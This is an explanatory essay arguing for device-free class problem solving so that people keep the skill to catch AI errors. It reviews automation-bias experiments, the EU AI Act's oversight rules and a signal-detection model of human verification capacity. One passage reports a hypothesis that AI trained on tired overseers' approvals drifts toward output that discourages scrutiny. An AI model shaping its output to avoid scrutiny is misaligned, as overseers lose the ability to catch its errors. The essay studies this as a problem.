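# Human skill in the age of capable AI: the case for solving problems in class without devices

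## What is the argument for problem solving without devices?

In problem solving without devices, students work through problems on paper or at a board, in a room with a teacher and with no phone, computer or other connected device (no-device conditions). Most of the grade comes from this work, and little from homework. The format is old, but some educators and AI researchers now give a recent reason for it. They argue that AI systems will keep making mistakes, that people will have to catch them, and that doing so requires unaided competence, meaning what a person can do or judge correctly without AI or other automated help.

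The question is pressing because AI can now do the coursework. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in August 2026 that AI can complete almost all the written assignments its undergraduates get (Spitalniak, 2026). *AI cheating agent* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes software that both completes college homework and submits it. In a College Board survey, an estimated 84% of high school students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

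### Karpathy's proposal

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and Tesla executive who now runs an education company, argued for this proposal before a school board in 2025 and summarised his remarks in a post that November (Karpathy, 2025). He wrote that teachers will never be able to tell whether a student used AI on homework, because students can defeat any detector, so schools should assume that students used AI for everything they did outside the classroom. Most grading therefore has to move into class, where a teacher can watch. Students who know they will be tested without AI keep a reason to learn the material. The aim is a student who uses AI well but "can also exist without it".

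Karpathy draws an analogy with calculators. Schools still teach arithmetic by hand even though calculators are everywhere, and one benefit is that a person who mistypes a number can see that the answer looks wrong and check it another way. He thinks this ability matters more with AI, which is "presently a lot more fallible" than a calculator and fails in more varied ways. The analogy would weaken if AI errors became rare, unless the remaining ones were more serious or harder to spot.

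A strict ban on devices goes further than Karpathy's proposal. He requires only that tests take place in class and lets the teacher set the conditions, which can include cheat sheets, open books, AI answers supplied by the teacher, or direct access to AI. He also says much more about grading than about practice. Under his proposal, students could do all their learning at home with AI, and the prospect of the test is supposed to make them do it properly.

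Karpathy's claim about detection is stronger than his argument needs. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy declares the war on AI homework lost* cites a study in which at least one detector worked reliably under the test conditions. But a teacher who accuses a student of cheating needs better evidence than the result of a tool that works under some conditions, and the case for moving graded work into class holds even if detection is merely unreliable.

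### The safety worry behind it

Karpathy's point about noticing wrong answers has a long history in the study of industrial automation. The classic text is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. In such systems, a computer handles normal running while a human operator watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they regard people as unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

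But routine work was also the operator's practice. A skilled operator can adjust a process in a few moves so that the output settles smoothly at its new level, while an unskilled one overshoots and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner on taking over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the situation probably calls for unusual actions. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall quickly what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected people who were taught the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it.

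Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Students have not yet acquired the skill, so another passage in Bainbridge fits their case better. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had often run those plants by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Skill formation, the process by which practice and instruction turn a novice into someone with unaided competence, fails in the later generation. Bainbridge reported this as a concern among people in the field, without data on the later generation, and the studies behind the paper are of plant operators and pilots. Showing that the same thing happens to a student learning algebra or programming would take separate evidence.

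Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to practice the task the machine normally does, through a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, might need the most spending on training. Device-free class work applies the same remedy in schools.

The paper that best explains why people should keep their skills also gives a reason to doubt that those skills will always be enough. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. And where a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check each decision in real time. Bainbridge concluded that a person monitoring such a computer has "an impossible task". More practice does not obviously fix either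 problem.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. Companies and regulators rely on human oversight of these agents, meaning people who monitor the system's work and have the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears down the abilities an overseer needs. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. They add that people who use AI while learning a new task may never build the foundations of expertise. They propose software interfaces that make the user pause at important points and, in the workplace, staff rotation and procedures that preserve professional skill.

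Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a similar worry, but he assumes that the machines work. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) estimates that the more than 100 billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Civilisation has lasted because every generation relearned it, since knowledge in books was of no use until people learned it. Machines that can both store knowledge and act on it remove the practical reason for relearning, and Russell thinks the resulting loss would be very hard to reverse. He calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, because years of hard study to acquire what a machine already has may seem pointless to any one person, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he added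 that grades, honours and prizes exist mostly because competence has been necessary, and that the habit of learning might decay very rapidly once it is not.

Unlike Bainbridge's argument, Russell's would give people a reason to keep their skills even if AI never made a mistake. It also explains why the choice might not belong to the student alone. If part of the benefit of learning goes to everybody else, students left to themselves will learn too little. Still, the argument is a conjecture about a world that does not yet exist, and Russell's solution, a broad cultural shift towards autonomy and ability, does not settle how to teach a mathematics lesson.

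AI safety researchers call the outcome Russell fears "enfeeblement". In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues describe people gradually handing more functions to AI because it is convenient, then having little incentive to gain knowledge or skills, and finally depending on AI completely because they have lost the know-how to do without it. The paper cites Russell's book for this, so it restates his argument rather than adding independent support.

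*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also raises this idea, using "enfeeblement" for any case in which AI assistance or interference leaves people physically or mentally weaker. It recommends tracking numeracy, literacy, attention span and working memory so that society would notice a decline. Schools already test numeracy and literacy, but a numeracy test taken with an AI at hand would mostly measure the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists possible losses, including the ability to recognise when an AI's recommendation is inappropriate, which is the ability most important to the argument for device-free work. These are all warnings about what could happen, and evidence that AI use changes what people can do has to come from experiments.

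### The premises

Put together, the case for device-free problem solving rests on seven claims.

1. Checking AI's work takes competence of one's own.
2. That competence matters more as AI improves.
3. People can still add something when AI outperforms experts.
4. People who learn with AI freely at hand build less unaided competence.
5. Solving problems in class without devices builds it.
6. Only such conditions reliably show whether students have it, and give them a strong reason to acquire it.
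7. The gains exceed the costs, and exceed what the alternatives would achieve.

The following sections test these premises in this order. A reader can accept some and reject others, and the conclusion does not depend equally on all of them.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why people should have these skills. As it stands, premise 1 is too vague to test. Gan and Gan (2026) offer a way to make it more precise in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Verification capacity is the ability of a person or organisation to detect a given kind of error without the usual automated check. They write that a claim about this capacity is informative only when it specifies which errors people must detect and what evidence they would still have. Detecting a slip in a calculation, an invented reference and a badly chosen method requires different knowledge in each case. Premise 3 matters most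 to the safety version of the argument. If people had nothing to add once AI was better than the experts, skill might still be worth having for Russell's reasons, but it would not help catch errors.

Premises 4 and 5 are both claims about cause and effect in learning, but one could be true and the other false. Students with a chatbot may practise cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside tool. They may go as far as deferral, which means accepting or submitting the tool's answer in place of their own judgement. Shen and Tamkin have tested the effect of AI help on learning in an experiment with programmers. But even solid evidence of harm would not show that a room without devices is the best remedy. Better-designed AI tutors might work as well, and so might having students work alone on paper at home, if teachers could trust them to do it.

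Premise 6 can be true even if premises 4 and 5 are false. A university that thinks AI is harmless to learning, or even helpful, still has to know whose work it is grading, which is one reason universities have been returning to supervised exams. Premise 7 is a comparison, and its result may differ between a primary school class of 25 and a university course of 600.

### Practice, measurement and incentive

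Device-free class work can do three separate jobs, and it helps to know which one an advocate has in mind.

Practice is the job closest to Bainbridge's remedy. A student tries a problem and gets stuck, and the teacher sees the working and steps in. Teachers call this formative assessment, because it is meant to help students learn. It doesn't need a grade or much policing, since a student who copies an answer mainly loses the practice, but it does need a lot of time.

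Measurement means finding out what a student can do, often in order to certify it, which makes the assessment summative. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, such as "this student can do calculus". Full marks on a take-home problem set used to be fair evidence for that conclusion, but they are now weak evidence because an AI could have done the work. Secure assessment takes place under conditions that give good grounds for believing the work is the student's own, such as supervision without devices or an oral examination. Security alone does not make a score valid, because a two-hour paper written entirely unaided may still be poor evidence of whether the student could carry a project through over several weeks.

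Unaided tests work as an incentive mostly outside the classroom, by giving students a reason to study properly beforehand, perhaps with an AI as tutor. They may take only a few hours of class time if they count for enough of the grade. But this incentive depends on students looking ahead. Some may respond to it by cramming in the last week after relying on AI all term, which probably isn't the kind of studying the teacher wanted.

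Real arrangements combine practice, measurement and incentive in different amounts. A weekly ungraded session at the board is nearly all practice, while a single final exam provides measurement and incentive but almost no practice. Evidence that an arrangement does one of these jobs is therefore not evidence that it does another. Supervised exams could stop cheating without helping students learn more, and students could learn a great deal by solving problems in class even if the work didn't count towards the grade.

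Karpathy's proposal relies on measurement and incentive. The broader proposal, in which students regularly solve problems in class, also relies on practice. Of the three, practice would take the most time away from other teaching.

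## Can people check AI work they could not do themselves?

People can easily check some AI work that they could not do themselves. Someone who could never have solved a sudoku can confirm a completed one by checking that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in turn takes 23 attempts, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. For work like this, the premise that checking AI takes competence of one's own is nearly false.

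Other work has no quick test. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood noticed that Kempe had swapped two sets of colours at once, and that the swaps could interfere with each other even though each was harmless alone. A reader could find that gap only by working through the case and looking for errors, which is much of what writing a proof involves.

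Checking a diagnosis is no easier than making one, because a radiologist has to read the scan to judge whether it shows a tumour. In security review, a claim that a program has a hole is easier to check than a claim that it is safe. A working attack proves that the hole exists, but to check that the program is safe, the reviewer has to think of attacks nobody has tried, and no number of passed tests rules them all out.

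Even when work has no quick test, judging it usually takes less skill than producing it. Mathematicians can often follow a proof they would never have found. But following it takes years of training, so the checker still needs to know the subject well. People also seem to check less when checking is harder. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently.

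### Students with a chatbot that makes mistakes

Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and several collaborators tested how well learners catch a chatbot's errors (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual mistakes. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. They could check its answers with an online textbook and search engines. Each response had a button for reporting a problem, and the team paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

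On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some people may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but the gap in scores suggests that most believed what they read.

Learners who knew less statistics beforehand suffered a bigger drop when they met errors, partly because of how people decided when to check. Many looked something up only if the chatbot contradicted what they already believed, and a beginner has few beliefs for it to contradict. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better. Other factors mattered too. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors, and people who trusted the chatbot less reported more. Li suggested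 that teachers might wait to introduce such chatbots until students know the basics of a concept.

### Cognitive surrender

Li's learners were studying unfamiliar material, so they could have missed errors because they didn't know enough. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that need almost no special knowledge. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

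Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, within the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short justification. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

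Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's output with little scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the person keeps reasoning. They add that surrender can be rational, since relying on a system that is usually better than oneself can be the best policy.

Answers to these puzzles, like sudoku solutions, are easier to check than a diagnosis. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not $1.10, so one addition shows the error. Many of the people who followed the AI could probably have done that addition, so the experiment measured willingness to check at least as much as ability. The 79.8% figure needs some care, because participants chose when to open the chat and those who did may have been the least sure of themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%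 does not have this weakness, since Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random.

Money and feedback together helped people reject wrong AI advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, so they still followed it more often than not. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which caused the improvement, and few jobs provide feedback after every decision. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered overall accuracy but did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad.

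In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking used the chat less and did better when it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI.

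### Beginners and experts in medicine

Medical studies can test more directly whether competence protects people from AI errors, because researchers can give beginners and experienced doctors the same cases. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, recruited 20 radiology residents, ten in their first three years of training and ten in their fourth or fifth. Each resident read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT-4 Turbo and two radiologists vetted. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that matched expert opinion and one with an estimate that was typically off by about 40 percentage points.

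The junior residents made much worse management decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy, when the AI's estimate was wrong. For cancers the AI had rated as low risk, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents' decisions. The seniors also recognized the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the juniors gave them 3.

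An older experiment, from 2023, is less reassuring about seniority. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by experience level, and the table shows them beside the residents' results.

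| Experiment | Readers | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, management decisions | Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram ratings | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

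Experience helped in both experiments, but very experienced radiologists still lost 37 points in one, while fourth-year residents lost almost nothing in the other. The residents may have found the errors easier to spot, because they read written findings next to a risk figure that was often absurd. The radiologists had to interpret images, where a wrong rating can look reasonable, and ten correct suggestions had already led them to trust the source. With ten residents in each group, chance may also have played a part.

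Studies with other aids mostly find that less experienced people are worse at judging AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, reports that medical students followed wrong advice most often, and the least experienced physicians were next. These two groups were also the most likely to reject correct advice.

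### Experts defer too

Even people who can do the work themselves do not always catch an AI's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each doctor answered a question alone, then saw the answer of an AI assistant running on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, along with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

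A citation lets a doctor check an answer against its source, but a source that only appears to support a wrong answer can lead an expert to abandon a correct one. When the doctors judged that no citation supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they kept their own in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. Judging whether a source really supports an answer also takes expertise.

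Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

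AI explanations do not always help people catch errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, 20 real cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained almost nothing. When the top entry was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for wrong advice that came with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. Results were similar for radiologists with shorter and longer careers, and for specialists working on cases in their own field.

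Warnings can help when they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how likely the recommendation was to be correct. That group scored 7.6 points higher. But three other AI models produced the traffic light, so these physicians had the protection of another automated check as well as their own knowledge.

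*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, found that reliance on the AI rose under time pressure, which is common in hospitals. Professional experience appeared to reduce that reliance.

The most favourable evidence comes from a lung pathology trial that used a real, mostly accurate AI aid. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. Pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of these cases, and a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6%. Experiments that plant errors in a third or half of the cases exaggerate how often AI will mislead people in practice. But the 0.6% is a share of all diagnoses, and the AI was right in most of them, so we can infer little from it about how often pathologists caught the AI's mistakes.

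### Teams of people and AI

A more damaging objection is that adding a competent person may make the result worse than leaving the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of many earlier studies in a 2024 meta-analysis. According to *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026), they found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks where one side was much stronger. Yang and Ma consider the evidence more mixed for complex work such as diagnosis.

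Later medical trials have not overturned the finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. They did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. Both groups improved, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

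In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI assistant was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Doctors who used it were right in 82.6%, which was better than they had done alone but worse than the assistant. They were right in 31 cases where the assistant was wrong. Where they did worse than the assistant, it was mostly because they trusted it too little. In 61 cases they kept their own wrong answer after seeing its correct one, and in six more they abandoned a right answer that it shared.

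The same doctors still caught 31 of the assistant's errors. If all errors are equally harmful, this team would have done better to accept every answer, but if some errors do much more harm than others, an overseer who lowers the average score may still be worth having.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Competence in a field does not guarantee that someone will catch an AI's mistakes. Experienced radiologists, practising dermatologists and physicians with AI training all followed wrong AI advice in their own fields, often after they had been right without it.

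Whether people need to be able to do a task to check it depends on the task. People can check a sudoku without being able to solve one, but for diagnosis, the evidence suggests that some competence is close to necessary. Chanda and colleagues again provide the most direct figures. When the doctor's own answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, the doctor ended with the right answer about two-thirds of the time. In the 44 cases where both were wrong, the doctor never ended with the right answer. Some of those doctors may have sensed that the advice was bad without knowing the right answer, which in real practice could have led to another test or a second opinion.

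These studies still have two weaknesses. First, they compare people who already differ in experience, and senior clinicians differ from students in other ways, including how much they trust AI. Trust itself mattered for both Li's learners and Shaw and Nave's participants. Second, none of the studies separates the ability to do a whole job from the ability to judge someone else's attempt. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that when work has no quick test, people who know the subject catch more errors than people who don't, provided they stop and form their own view. It is still unclear how much of that knowledge comes from doing the work by hand.

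### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law already relies on people to catch errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Mitchell and colleagues write that the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene.

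Staying alert to automation bias is harder than it sounds. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its flaws, yet wrong advice still lowered their performance by 14 points. Awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard if the overseer has neither the time nor the information to form an independent opinion.

Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Without these, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They also describe three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the AI can together achieve what neither could alone. The team experiments suggest that people and AI rarely meet the third standard.

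Their framework also makes oversight depend less on each person's skill, because it divides the work. A radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches error rates across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can order the model to be retrained. Of the three, only the radiologist needs to be able to read a scan, though someone has to supply the correct diagnoses that the developer uses to measure errors.

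Mitchell and colleagues list abilities that an overseer must have while doing the job, but the list doesn't cover how the overseer keeps them. A hospital could satisfy every item by appointing a skilled radiologist, then have that person approve AI reports for ten years without ever reading a scan unaided. Mitchell and colleagues also object that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the demands placed on them at each decision.

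### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through fatigue. A person using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while judging plans, tool calls and permission requests that arrive faster than anyone can review them. After enough requests, people approve without reading. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

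The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signals of user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may push the systems towards output that discourages scrutiny, weakening oversight further. This is a position paper, and it does not test the hypothesis.

The paper argues that relying on AI makes people think less in the moment and also erodes their skills over time. The experiments above support the first claim, since people with an AI answer in front of them think less about the question. Lasting loss of skill is harder to show. The paper relies partly on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, but measurements of colonoscopy performance and pilots' skills test this more directly.

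Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. They argue that users can assess the documents a search engine returns but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Shaw and Nave's results give some support to the idea that people can adapt, because feedback and rewards doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice. But this kind of adaptation depends on people learning that they were wrong, and an overseer who misses an error may never find out.

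Others expect better tools to solve the problem by providing clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but object that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface relieves exhaustion after hours of approvals. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, one format of explanation helped radiologists and another led them to accept more errors, which supports both sides.

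The remaining view is that oversight will become obsolete as alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, succeeds. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would need, and that safety rules currently require oversight. They add that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the preferences come from people whose judgement has declined. This is a good reply about present systems, but it does not show that people will always need to check AI, because the less often an AI errs, the less harm results from an inattentive overseer.

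Their remedies include the one Bainbridge proposed, regular practice of the underlying task without the machine. Others apply when the overseer makes a decision. The overseer can record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, or the organisation can plant errors in the output and see whether the overseer finds them. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so an employer that wants staff to keep practising will probably have to require it and pay for the time.

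## Why might human skill matter more as AI improves?

People who argue that human skill matters more as AI improves can mean several things. Each hour of skilled human work might become worth more. Skill might become scarcer because fewer people practise. A lack of skill might do more harm because organisations have come to rely on AI. Or society might need more skill than employers and students will pay for, which could happen even if the total need falls because better AI leaves people fewer mistakes to catch. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

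### Scoring the ability to catch errors

Gan and Gan give the most explicit account in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They imagine an organisation whose staff review changes to an important software service with the help of an automated checker. The checker works well and speeds up reviewing, but the staff get less practice at finding problems unaided. Then the checker becomes unavailable, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers all of the work. Gan and Gan want to know how many errors the staff would then catch.

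Signal detection theory is a standard method for scoring people or instruments that have to tell two things apart. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faulty items they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every sound item.

The theory combines them into one measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions follow a bell curve centred on zero for sound items and an identical curve centred higher up for faulty ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The reviewer picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. A cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above zero flags 5% of sound items. If d′ is also 1.645, the curve for faulty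 items is centred on the cut-off, so the reviewer catches half of them.

In symbols, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, a reviewer who catches half of all errors with 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who catches 78.9% of errors with 20% false alarms has z-values of 0.803 and −0.842, which gives the same d′. The two reviewers are equally good at telling good work from bad, but the second objects more readily.

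### A better checker and a weaker reserve

When sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. In the model, the total is a baseline of 0.25 that people have without special training, plus whatever the staff's skill adds, plus whatever the checker adds while it is running. The organisation decides how much effort to put into keeping its staff skilled, either by training them or by having them do some routine work by hand, which is slower. It bears all the harm from the errors it misses, and it knows that skills fade.

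Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker, which is unavailable about a fifth of the time. The table shows their state after a long period without interruptions, with 5% false alarms throughout.

| Checker | Checker's own d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill (d′² above baseline) | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
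|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strongest checker fails, the staff have the baseline of 0.25 plus their own 0.48, for a total of 0.73. The square root gives a d′ of 0.854. A typical faulty item is therefore 0.791 standard deviations below the cut-off of 1.645, and the staff catch only 21.5% of faulty items. While the checker works, the total is 16.73 and d′ is 4.09, so a typical faulty item is 2.445 standard deviations above the cut-off and the organisation catches 99.3%. The staff with the weakest checker have 5.37 of their own, which gives a d′ of 2.317, and they catch about 75% when they are alone.

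The same formula shows why the organisation lets skill decline. If staff with a skill of 0.48 gain one more unit, detection rises from 53% to 64% with the weakest checker running, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest, which hardly justifies the cost of the training. With no checker, it rises from 21.5% to 37%. A better checker therefore makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days. During a failure, skill is as useful as ever, but the organisation has much less of it.

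This can happen without anyone being short-sighted, and the strongest checker is still the best one to buy. Averaged over working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During interruptions alone, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest. The staff also regain their skill, because they start practising again as soon as the checker fails.

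An organisation whose staff lack skill can catch more errors by lowering its cut-off and accepting more false alarms. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is 0.842. The staff who had the strongest checker have a d′ of 0.854, just above the cut-off, so they catch slightly more than half of the errors (50.6%, before rounding). But they also hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50. With the same cut-off, the staff who had the weakest checker would catch about 93% of the errors.

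### Why retraining on demand comes too late

The organisation might plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Suppose they need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and retraining takes four periods to help. Even if retraining starts as soon as the checker fails, the staff must handle the current decision and the next three unaided. If their skill is 1 when the checker fails, it then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, so they meet the standard only for the first decision. To still have a skill level of 1 at the fourth, they need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

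The loss rate and the lag are invented, but the requirement grows quickly with the lag. If training took ten periods instead of four to help, the staff would have to start at 2.58. The requirement is lower if trainees are already being trained, if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if the organisation can safely postpone its decisions.

Gan and Gan also point out that an organisation can minimise its expected losses and still be badly prepared for a failure, because a rare event gets little weight in an average. If the organisation with the strongest checker had to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any moment, its costs would rise by about 15%. The same rule would not raise costs for the other two organisations, because they already hold enough skill.

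### How far the model reaches

Gan and Gan prove that a better checker never raises the amount an organisation invests in skill and can lower it. The proof covers a two-period version of the decision and requires a condition about false alarms. That condition holds if the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%, or if the checker catches at least half of the errors using only the baseline evidence. The size of the effect is less certain, because the detection rates in the table come from a simulation with chosen parameters and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

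The model treats the staff and the checker as independent sources of evidence that can replace each other. But some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, in which case a better tool might give an organisation reason to keep more skill. The staff must also notice that the checker has failed. If they don't, automation bias could make things worse than the model predicts, because people would keep trusting the failed checker. The model also holds the error rate constant, although a software change that disables the checker could easily introduce errors too.

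The strongest objection is probably to the assumption that people are the fallback. An organisation may need few or no skilled staff if it has a second, independent checker or can suspend the service until the first checker is repaired. Gan and Gan accept this, and their argument applies where a decision cannot wait and no other check remains.

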